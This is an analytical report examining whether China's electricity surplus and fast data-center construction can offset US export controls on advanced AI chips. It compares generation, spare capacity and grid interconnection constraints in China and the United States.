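# Can abundant electricity and fast data-center construction make up for restricted AI chips?

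## The claim that electricity can make up for weaker chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Together with several allies, it also restricts the machines that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. But China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Some executives and commentators conclude that China can use this electricity to run larger numbers of weaker chips, and so obtain the computing power that the restrictions are meant to deny it.

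The question matters for more than trade policy. Anyone who hopes to limit dangerous AI development by controlling chips needs to know whether a country short of good chips can make up for it by powering more of the weaker ones.

### Chips, compute and power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training and running it consist mostly of multiplying and adding. An AI chip is a processor that performs many thousands of these operations at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, can perform about a thousand trillion (10^15) operations per second at a precision common in training. If memory supplies numbers too slowly, even a fast processor is idle much of the time, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it.

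"Compute" means computing power for AI, and it can refer to a rate (the operations per second that a stock of chips can perform) or a total (the operations that go into a training run). Ten thousand H100s have a rated output of about 10^19 operations per second, so 100 days at that rate would come to roughly 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the rated output, because chips sit idle during repairs and while data arrives from memory or other chips.

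Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the rated output of one H100. A data center with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 chips of half that rating has 1,500 H100e. This unit can overstate the performance of weaker chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire notes that the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, has a rated output close to the H100's. But researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performs only 60 percent as well. By their measure, 1,000 910Cs do the work of 600 H100s, even though they would count as more than 600 H100e.

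With electricity, it also matters whether a figure measures power or energy. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts of power uses 1 kilowatt-hour of energy in half an hour. For whole countries, the units are gigawatts (GW, a million kilowatts) and terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes one gigawatt as roughly enough for a small American city. Installed capacity, in gigawatts, is the most power a country's generators could produce at one moment. Generation, in terawatt-hours, is the energy they produce over a period. The two are linked by the capacity factor, which is a generator's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 1 GW plant that never stopped would generate 8.76 TWh in a year, while a 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 15 percent would generate about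 1.3 TWh. Much of the public argument about China cites gigawatts of new capacity, which alone don't show how much electricity the new plants will generate.

A data center's IT power is the power its computing equipment draws. The whole site draws more, mainly for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total power divided by IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 megawatts from the grid. The amount of compute the site gets from that power depends on performance per watt, the operations per second that a chip or system delivers for each watt it draws. A country with less efficient chips can try to compensate by using more of them, but it then needs more electricity, more buildings and more networking.

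### The restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export rules, issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. According to McGuire, the chip rules banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product.

A second set of controls covered manufacturing. Under the rules described in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a license to supply Chinese factories making processors at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or below. Corresponding limits applied to two kinds of memory. If a factory was Chinese-owned, officials would presume that the license should be denied. The nanometer figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in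 the same area and less energy per operation. In December 2025 McGuire judged that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could not produce chips beyond the 7-nanometer generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100. This limit is the main reason China's own AI chips are weaker.

BIS revised the rules in October 2023 and April 2024, and on December 2, 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organizations to a list of restricted buyers. The memory control applies to certain foreign-made HBM as well as American products, which matters because two of the three main manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. Since then, a Chinese company that designs a good processor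 and finds a factory to make it has also needed to find a supply of HBM.

The US then loosened its export controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. McGuire puts the H200's processing power at more than six times that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a given chip to China to half the number shipped to US customers. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

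These measures restrict chips and what goes into making them. China can still expand its electricity supply and build data centers, and the claim that it can make up for weaker chips is based on its ability to do so.

### Why the amount of compute matters for rules on AI

An AI regime is a set of national or international rules that limits which AI systems may be developed or run. Its designers need something physical to count, and chips are an attractive choice because only a few factories can make the best ones and an advanced AI system needs large numbers of them. How useful the count is depends on coverage, the share of the world's relevant compute that the rules reach.

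Suppose the countries inside a regime hold 95 of every 100 units of compute and a country outside it holds the other 5, so coverage is 95 percent. If the outsider can quadruple its compute by adding electricity and older chips, it holds 20 units out of 115, and coverage falls to about 83 percent. The greater worry may be that the outsider can now attempt a training run four times as large. If this approach fails, the outsider stays near 5 units until it finds better chips or many more of them, and chip controls achieve most of what their designers hope for.

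This applies even if China joined a regime. Inspectors would still have to decide whether large data centers full of older chips count, which depends on how much useful work those chips can do together.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

The phrase "electron gap" comes from OpenAI. On October 27, 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that limited US electricity supply threatened the country's advantage in AI. He wrote that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW, and he asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. He also asked for wider tax credits, federal loans and faster permits, all of which would help OpenAI carry out its building plans. Lehane was warning about an American shortage and did not claim that China could use electricity in place of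 chips, although people often cite the gap as though he had.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large data centers in the United States, went further, predicting on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis in January 2026 that on current trends "China will far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute". His reasoning rested only partly on electricity. He also expected China to "figure out the chips" and probably to have more of them than anyone else, according to climateerinvest's *Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'* (2026), which reposts a Business Insider report. Musk was therefore forecasting an end to the chip shortage, not claiming that electricity makes it harmless. In July he gave China a "good chance" of leading the world in AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026).

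Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made this claim without qualification in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel pressed him on whether selling chips to China was wise, Huang replied that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could put "4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy’s free". He said that abundant energy "makes up for chips" and that performance per watt doesn't matter to a country with unlimited electricity. He added that 7-nanometer chips are roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and that China has empty data centers with power already connected.

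Huang had a commercial interest in this view. If China can reach its goals without American chips, export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and achieve little. His emphasis had also been different four months earlier, at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said then that China had twice as much energy but that the United States was "generations ahead on chips", and he warned against complacency (CSIS, transcript of *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

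Even in April, Huang did not predict that China would match the United States, which he estimated had a hundred times more compute than anywhere else. He argued that China had already passed the amount needed for the dangers that worried Patel, such as AI systems that find and exploit software flaws. Patel answered that there is no single threshold, because more compute allows a better model and more copies of it. Musk was talking about whether China could match the United States, so evidence against his claim may not refute Huang's. Whether a country has enough compute for such dangers is usually the more pressing concern for an AI regime.

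Chinese state media have also made the argument, though more cautiously. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), in the state-owned *China Daily*, described Beijing as turning the electron gap into a "strategic counterweight" to American export controls. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told the paper that cheap power built quickly "may provide a critical workaround" to chip sanctions.

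McGuire is among the sceptics. He lists power generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States, but argues that Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to compensate for their lower quality. Patel raised the same doubt, along with one about memory. Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner agrees that China has the energy but sees an American edge in chips and models.

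### The argument in six premises

Huang's version moves quickly from energy to compute. Written out in full, the argument needs six separate things to be true.

1. **China has the electricity or can add it.** The supply has to cover new data centers on top of factories, homes and electric vehicles, at every hour that the chips run.
2. **China's grid can deliver it to data centers.** Surplus power in one province is of no use to a data center in another without transmission lines and a connection.
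3. **China can build the data centers fast.** Huang told his Washington audience that an American project takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, and that Chinese builders move much faster.
4. **Weaker chips cost only more energy and money.** If a chip does half the work, a second one makes up the difference, and the owner pays for the extra chip, its power and its floor space.
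5. **Many weak chips can work as one system.** Training a large model divides one calculation among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Huang's answer to doubts on this point was that Huawei is a networking company and knows how to connect them.
6. **China can get enough of them.** The chips may come from Chinese factories, from licensed imports or from smugglers, but they have to exist in sufficient numbers.

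The first three premises concern places to plug chips in. The fourth and fifth determine how many weak chips it takes to replace a strong one, and therefore how many are "enough" in the sixth. If two weak chips replace one strong chip, matching a million strong chips takes two million weak ones. At five to one, about the gap McGuire measured between the best American and Chinese chips in late 2025, it takes five million, or more if some of their output is lost in coordination.

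A shortfall in any one of these inputs can cap the total, however plentiful the others are. Economists call the input in shortest supply the binding constraint. For example, a company with a 100-megawatt site could run 100,000 chips that each need 1 kilowatt, cooling included. If it owns only 20,000, it leaves 80 megawatts unused. Another 100 megawatts would not increase its compute, but another 20,000 chips would double it without any new power plant. If the company has processors but no memory to go with them, it can run nothing, regardless of how much electricity it has.

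The input that limits AI computing can differ between countries. In Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to* (2026), Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution says of American developers that the limit is "not chip availability, it’s availability of power". Musk made the same point at Davos in January 2026, when he predicted that companies would soon be producing "more chips than we can turn on — except for China". People who wait years for a grid connection have good reason to regard electricity as the scarce input. But their experience is weak evidence about a country where power may be plentiful and chips scarce, because there may be no chips there to use additional power. Huang replied to Patel that China is not short of chips, that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that memory was plentiful too. He was then arguing that few chips are missing, and no longer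 that energy makes up for missing chips.

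## How much electricity China and the United States generate and add

China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, 4.8 percent more than in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). That is about 2.4 times the 4,429 TWh that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports for American power plants of at least one megawatt in *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. EIA estimates that small solar systems, mostly on roofs, generated another 93 TWh, which lowers the ratio to 2.3.

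China's lead looks larger when measured in gigawatts of capacity. At the end of 2025, China had 3,891 GW installed and the United States had 1,281 GW, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio for capacity added that year was about 10 to 1. China added 543 GW, according to Energy Connects, and American developers added 53 GW, their highest total since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Lehane's letter for OpenAI used figures for added capacity, which make the gap look widest.

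### Converting new capacity into electricity

A plant's expected yearly output in terawatt-hours is its capacity in gigawatts times 8.76 times its capacity factor. The Chinese communiqué gives enough data to calculate the capacity factor. For example, China's solar capacity averaged about 1,045 GW over 2025 and would have produced about 9,150 TWh at full power. It produced 1,173 TWh, a capacity factor of 13 percent. The table uses the same method for each source. Its solar and wind additions come from pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the others are derived from the communiqué's growth rates.

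| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor | Possible yearly output of the new plants (TWh) | Actual change in the source's generation, 2024 to 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 359 | +334 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 229 | +131 |
| Thermal (mostly coal) | 91 | 48% | 383 | −45 |
| Hydropower | 13 | 38% | 43 | +36 |
| Nuclear | 1.6 | 90% | 13 | +34 |
| Total | about 540 | | about 1,030 | about +485 |

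(The last column does not add up exactly because the published growth rates are rounded.)

If the new plants run as much as existing ones of the same type, they can produce about 1,030 TWh a year, an average of 117 GW. That is little more than a fifth of their combined capacity, mostly because solar makes up 58 percent of the new capacity but only 35 percent of the possible output. Nuclear plants produce about seven times as much per gigawatt as solar, but China added very few of them in 2025.

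The American figure also shrinks when converted from capacity to annual generation. Large solar farms in the United States generated 296 TWh in 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026), which implies a capacity factor of about 25 percent. At that rate, the 27 GW of new solar farms would generate about 60 TWh a year. Another 15 GW of the American additions were batteries, which generate no electricity. If the remaining 11 GW has a capacity factor of 40 percent, roughly the average for American gas plants, it would generate 38 TWh a year. The total is just under 100 TWh, so the ratio of Chinese to American additions stays near 10 to 1.

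The gap is much narrower in added generation than in added capacity. Chinese generation rose by about 485 TWh in 2025 and American generation by 130 TWh, a ratio of less than 4 to 1, according to pv magazine (2026). The difference between the two measures is mainly due to coal. China's thermal generation fell that year for the first time in a decade, according to The Standard's *Renewables push China's fossil-fuelled power into first annual drop in 10 years*, even though the country built 91 GW of thermal plants. Wind and solar met the growth in demand, and the larger thermal fleet ran less. Additions in gigawatts therefore overstate how much more electricity China produces each year, but some of the difference is capacity that could run if needed.

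### The pace in 2026 and the plan to 2030

China is adding generating capacity more slowly in 2026 than it did in 2025. At the end of October 2026 it had 4,160 GW, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to official figures in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is about 270 GW more than in December 2025, whereas the published growth rates imply a gain of about 400 GW in the same months of 2025. Solar additions have halved. Developers finished about 140 GW in the last two months of 2025. If they do so again, China will add around 410 GW in 2026.

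American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including 24 GW of batteries. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026), EIA expects power-sector generation to rise 2.7 percent this year, to almost 4,390 TWh, and then 1.2 percent in 2027. These figures exclude plants that factories and other businesses run for themselves. In January, EIA (2026) had forecast growth of only 1.1 percent for 2026. The increase it now expects this year is about 115 TWh, and Chinese consumption grew by nearly three times that amount in the first ten months of the year.

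Yew and Wen report that China's current five-year plan sets a government target of adding 1,500 GW of generating capacity from 2026 to 2030, with renewable sources supplying two-thirds of it. That is equivalent to 300 GW a year, which China has comfortably exceeded lately. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts additions of more than 3,400 GW over the same period in its base case, according to Energy Connects. That would require 680 GW a year, more than China has ever added, and BloombergNEF made the forecast before this year's fall in solar construction was visible. Additions of about 410 GW in 2026 would fall between the two annual rates, closer to the government target.

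Even the smaller figure would probably be enough to meet growing demand. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects Chinese electricity demand to grow 3.9 percent a year through 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Rystad*. That would add about 2,200 TWh to the 10,400 TWh that China consumed in 2025. A thousand gigawatts of wind and solar, in the proportions that China built in 2025, would supply about 1,350 TWh of the increase. The plan's other 500 GW could supply the rest with a capacity factor of about 20 percent, far below that of Chinese coal plants today. But this calculation uses yearly totals, and data centers also need power when wind and solar produce little, such as on windless evenings.

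### What counts as spare electricity

A country cannot store much electricity, so "spare" capacity means plants that could run but don't. The two ways to measure it give different answers.

Over the whole of 2025, China's thermal plants produced 48 percent of the electricity they could have. Raising that share by one percentage point would yield about 135 TWh more per year, as much as 15 GW of data centers use in a year at constant full load. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, identifies underused coal plants as China's easiest source of additional power. It estimates that by 2030 China could reliably supply 280 GW of data centers, on top of normal growth in other demand, at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour. This capacity is more than double the report's estimate for the United States.

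The other way is to look at the hour of highest demand. A coal plant that is idle on a mild spring night may be needed on a hot August evening, when air conditioners are on and solar output is fading. Planners therefore watch the reserve margin, and Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) puts the usual target at 15 percent or more of peak demand.

In a widely repeated estimate from November 2025, Goldman Sachs analyst Hongcen Wei projected that China would have about 400 GW of "effective" spare capacity in 2030, compared with about 120 GW of expected demand from all the world's data centers, according to *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (Cingari, 2025). *2026 Outlook* (Struyven, Dart and colleagues, 2025), a Goldman report from the following month, explains that this measure counts only the capacity that can supply power during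 the summer peak, heavily discounting weather-dependent sources, and subtracts peak demand. The report projects 360 GW of spare capacity in 2028 on this basis. It bases future supply on China's energy targets and five-year plan, and future demand on the recent relationship between electricity and economic growth, adjusted upward for data centers.

China would need to hold back some of the 400 GW to keep its grid safe. Wei put the spare capacity at 25 percent of peak demand, which implies a peak of about 1,600 GW. If China kept a 15 percent reserve, new data centers could draw roughly 140 GW. That is about a third of the 400 GW, but still more than Goldman expected data centers worldwide to need.

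The United States has a much tighter electricity supply than China. Its effective spare capacity fell from 26 to 19 percent of peak demand in five years, and eight of its 13 regional markets were already at or below 15 percent when Wei wrote. Goldman expects almost all of them to be short of spare capacity by 2030.

### Whether other users absorb the new supply

A sceptic can object that users other than data centers already buy China's new electricity. Industry took 63 percent of the country's consumption in the first ten months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). In the United States, industry buys about 26 percent of the electricity that utilities sell. China's total consumption in the same ten months rose by about 320 TWh from a year earlier. Industry accounted for about 220 TWh of that increase, vehicle charging for 54 TWh, and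 the official category for internet data services for only 26 TWh.

Cooling adds sudden peaks in demand. Household consumption was 23.9 percent higher in October 2025 than a year earlier, which the agency attributes to unusual heat in eastern and central China. The following October, in milder weather, it fell 6.4 percent. China's current building spree began after the country ran short of power in 2021 and 2022 (Murtaugh 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*).

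The consumption figures don't show how much more electricity power plants could have produced. Plants generate roughly what customers use, so existing customers will appear to absorb nearly all new supply in any country, however many plants stand idle. China's capacity grew 10.9 percent in the year to October 2026, three times as fast as its consumption. The average generator ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, 214 fewer than a year earlier. China was adding plants faster than it found uses for them. Some of the lost hours reflect the growing share of solar, which can't run at night, but thermal plants were also running less before this year.

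Beijing seems to regard its excess wind and solar power as a problem that AI can help solve. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, an analysis for Carnegie China, Ma (2026) interprets the energy plan published in June as an attempt to use data centers to absorb the excess.

Goldman's projection also includes demand from factories and vehicles, since it ties total demand to economic growth. Its weak point is the assumed growth rate. If China's peak demand grew one percentage point a year faster than Goldman assumed, it would be about 80 GW higher by 2030, leaving about 60 GW for new data centers instead of 140 GW. But so far consumption has grown slightly more slowly than Rystad expects for the rest of the decade, by 5 percent in 2025 and 3.7 percent in the first ten months of 2026.

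### How much of it data centers use

Internet data services used 89 TWh in those ten months, 1 percent of Chinese consumption, and their use was growing 41 percent a year. Rystad puts data centers at 1.2 percent of demand in 2025, or about 125 TWh. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, which presents Rystad's forecast, puts them at 289 TWh in 2030, or 2.3 percent. The forecast counts only projects that companies have announced, and Rystad says more are likely to follow. BloombergNEF expects a share of about 2 percent.

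The forecast from Wood Mackenzie, another energy consultancy, is well above both. *Powering China's data centres*, by Flowers and Thompson, reports the firm's July 2025 forecast that Chinese data centers will use 479 TWh by 2030, about 3.5 percent of the electricity it expects China to generate. The two firms differ more on the starting point than on growth. Wood Mackenzie's growth rate of 17 percent a year is slightly lower than Rystad's 19 percent, but its forecast implies that Chinese data centers already used about 220 TWh in 2025. The official category is smaller than either firm's estimate, probably because it leaves out data centers owned by companies in other industries.

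Data centers use a much larger share of electricity in the United States than in China, though estimates here vary too. Goldman puts the share at 6 percent now and 11 percent by 2030, while BloombergNEF projects almost 7 percent for 2030, according to Energy Connects. But in a separate outlook, BloombergNEF expects American data centers to draw an average of 48.3 GW in 2026. That is about 420 TWh over the year, or more than 9 percent of what the country generated in 2025, so the two BloombergNEF figures almost certainly don't measure the same thing. BloombergNEF also expects data centers to cause 38 percent of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with only 6 percent in China, so a similar building program would strain the American system far more.

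The first premise, that China has abundant electricity, therefore holds at the national level. Wood Mackenzie's forecast of data-center demand, the highest for China, amounts to a constant 55 GW in 2030. The cautious reading of Goldman's figures leaves room for 140 GW beyond the data centers already in Goldman's forecast. Goujon and colleagues likewise conclude that electricity supply does not limit Chinese AI, even after allowing for less efficient Chinese chips.

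But this also weakens the claim that more electricity will give China more compute. China already has idle generators, and data centers use only 1 or 2 percent of its electricity, so generation is not what limits Chinese compute. More power plants would help only where a data center has chips but cannot get power, and whether power reaches it depends on the grid.

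## Whether the grid can deliver that power to data centers

A large data center needs hundreds of megawatts at one site, nearly every hour of the year. Many American AI projects lose time waiting for a grid connection. China's grid has more spare capacity, although much of its surplus wind and solar power is far from the coastal cities where its big technology companies are based.

### How a large user gets connected

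Suppose a company wants 300 MW for a new site. It applies to the local utility with the location, the load and the date it wants to start. It usually also has to pay a deposit and show that it controls the land. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and simulate bad conditions, such as a hot evening when a major line fails. If another line would overload or the voltage would drop too low, they work out which upgrades would prevent it.

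Next, the company and the utility settle who pays for the upgrades, and the utility applies for permits and orders equipment. A 300 MW site draws its power from high-voltage transmission lines, so it needs a substation with large transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear (breakers and switches) to isolate faults before they damage anything else. After crews install and test the equipment, the utility turns on the power, often in stages as the data center fills with chips.

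The studies are slow partly because each result depends on which other projects go ahead. If a large project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for the others. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its studies of new plants and large users take a projected two years, according to *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes some of the cost and delay to planners assuming that everything on a site draws power at once.

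Equipment is the other large source of delay. *The Great Power Up*, a guide to the power shortage by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that waits for large transformers have grown from months to years and that gas turbines are even scarcer. Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025. A company that orders a transformer only after the studies finish could therefore wait more than four years for its connection, even if permits and construction added no time.

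### The queue for new power plants

Power plants go through a similar process before they can feed electricity into the grid. Most published figures for American interconnection queues count these plants, not data centers. Delays in connecting plants can still affect data centers, because a utility short of generation may hesitate to accept a large new user.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, publishes the standard count of power projects waiting to connect to the US grid. Its July 2026 edition found 2,061 GW of generation and storage in this queue at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. That is 1.6 times the country's installed capacity, but developers had completed only 13 percent of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and had withdrawn 75 percent. At the same completion rate, today's queue would yield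 about 270 GW. Paperwork is not the only obstacle, since many applicants never find land, a buyer for their power or a lender, and more than 40 percent withdraw even after signing a connection agreement.

Plants that do get built take a long time. In 2025, the median wait was well over three years from request to agreement and more than five years from request to operation.

The queue has shrunk since it peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the application-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, counted 1,919 GW at the end of June 2026. Most of the decline comes from developers withdrawing requests. In 2025 they withdrew more than 750 GW and finished 53 GW of new capacity. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, attributes much of the withdrawn capacity to reforms by the grid operators in California,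 New York and the PJM region. These reforms discourage speculative applications, which should speed up studies for the remaining projects.

PJM has cleared the backlog from its old queue. In August it accepted 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity into a new study process designed to take one to two years, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). Those plants will still need equipment and construction crews after the studies end, so few of them can supply power before the end of the decade.

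### Thin reserves in the PJM region

The January 2026 ten-year outlook from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, projects that summer peak demand could rise by 224 GW by 2035, compared with 132 GW in the previous edition, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. New data centers account for most of the increase. NERC considers Texas, parts of the Pacific Northwest, PJM, and the grid covering much of the Midwest at high risk of a shortage within five years, according to Utility Dive.

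NERC's outlook may underestimate future supply. *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* (Brooks, 2026) found that the outlook appears to assume less new generation than other forecasts do. The near-term outlook has also improved. In its summer 2026 assessment, NERC counted 58 GW of added summer capacity and four areas at risk, down from six the year before, Utility Dive reports. NERC officials said that trouble connecting data centers was making demand harder to forecast. Data centers don't strain the grid while they wait to be connected, so some of the improvement may come from these delays.

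PJM holds auctions in which it pays plant owners in advance to be available when demand is highest, counting each plant only at the output it can be relied on to deliver. In July 2026 it bought capacity for the year beginning in June 2028. Including the plants that some utilities supply for themselves, it secured 149,182 MW, which was 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires, according to PJM (2026). The previous auction fell short by about 6,500 MW and was the first to leave the whole region short.

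High prices have so far brought little new supply. The July auction reached its price cap of $325 per megawatt per day, yet new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 MW. PJM expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent for that year, below the 20 percent target that Utility Dive reports. That would leave PJM with less spare capacity if several plants failed during a heat wave, though blackouts are not inevitable. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026), an inquiry into the first of the two shortfalls, describes a "transition gap" in which demand has temporarily outgrown construction.

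PJM plans an emergency purchase to fill the gap. Bidding would open on March 1, 2027, contracts would last up to 15 years, and the large users behind the growth would bear the cost, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). But utilities in the region have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, Howland reported in November in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). The shortfall was only about 5 percent of the region's supply, so a modest error in forecasting data-center demand could create or remove it. Such errors are likely because developers often apply in several places for one project.

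### Federal rules for large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. A data center that connects directly to the transmission system does not fall clearly under either jurisdiction.

In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for data centers and other large users. It asked for faster studies and clearer accounts of who pays, among other things. The orders don't cover utilities outside those six regions, though the commission's chairman encouraged them to file their own proposals, according to the law firm Steptoe. Most of Texas, a popular place to build data centers, has a separate grid that FERC doesn't regulate in this way.

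PJM proposed connecting large users quickly, on the condition that it could cut their supply in an emergency if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of this plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The operators filed their responses to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposes to study new plants and new users together, in one year instead of two (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). It would require money and proof of readiness earlier, to weed out speculative projects. Writing for the trade association of large corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*) argues that a combined queue would slow connections for both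 plants and customers. PJM has asked for a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027, and the region's data centers depend on the existing process until then.

### Whether AI companies can go around the grid

In late 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers would be 44 GW short of power over the following three years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said around the same time that his company was short of power rather than chips. According to the newsletter ruima, he explained that chips would sit idle without buildings that already had electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* had already called electricity the tightest constraint on American compute.

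The best-known reply is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), an essay by a research group that collects data on AI. It accepts that connecting to the grid can be very slow, and mentions transmission lines that need the approval of 1,700 landowners. But it argues that American electricity supply stayed flat for decades mainly because demand did. Now that demand is rising, AI companies can pay far more for power than other customers, because chips cost them roughly ten times as much as electricity does. If power prices tripled, chips would still be the larger expense. PJM's capped auction price supports this point. It comes to about $120 million a year for a gigawatt of capacity, while Epoch puts the cost of building a gigawatt of data centers at $30 billion.

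Epoch assumes that American AI will need about 100 GW by 2030, above its initial range of 30 to 80 GW. It then considers several power sources that don't require waiting for an ordinary grid connection.

| Source | Epoch's estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | More than 200 GW by 2030 from the two manufacturers with published plans | Customers worldwide compete for them, and only about 80 percent of the capacity counts as reliable at peak demand |
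| Solar | 200 GW installed over five years, worth about 40 GW to data centers | No output at night, and each gigawatt needs about 30 square kilometers |
| Batteries | About 100 GW by 2030 | They store electricity but don't generate it |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW if data centers forgo 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption | Operators must reliably cut their use when the grid is short |

The estimate for flexible demand is high because a data center that cuts back during the few hours of highest demand can run on otherwise idle generators for the rest of the year. Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's electricity equals 22 hours at full load, which the estimate spreads over about 85 hours of partial cuts. The estimate covers only generation, so it doesn't guarantee that the lines into any particular site can carry the power.

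Flexible demand also needs rules that reward it. Google has agreed to flexible-demand arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, but many data-center companies opposed PJM's attempt to make cuts mandatory. FERC has since said that users who can limit the power they draw should have access to new kinds of transmission service, including a temporary service while upgrades are under way. PJM's November proposal includes these services.

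Turbine production is a harder limit. GE Vernova, one of the three largest manufacturers, plans to make 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens plans 22 GW a year through 2027 and more than 30 GW in 2028. Together they would make about 140 GW worldwide from 2026 to 2028. GE Vernova gets about 40 percent of its revenue from the United States, and Siemens gets about 20 percent. If those shares roughly match where the turbines go, about 40 GW would reach the United States, and grid planners would count on a little over 30 GW of it. Even if AI companies bought all of these turbines, they would not cover Morgan Stanley's 44 GW. Mitsubishi Heavy, the third large manufacturer, would add to the supply, but utilities also want turbines to replace old coal plants.

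The backlog makes it hard to order more turbines. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 GW of turbine orders and reservations, equal to four years of output at its 2026 rate. Epoch argues that AI companies can outbid other customers for places in the queue. They probably can, but other customers would then go without turbines, so Epoch's argument is stronger as a forecast for AI than for the American grid as a whole.

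AI companies can also buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines. These sometimes cost over 50 percent more, but they can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large, efficient gas plant. Elon Musk's xAI rented gas turbines before it had a grid connection, ran some before it had permits, and bought a gas plant abroad to take apart and ship to the United States.

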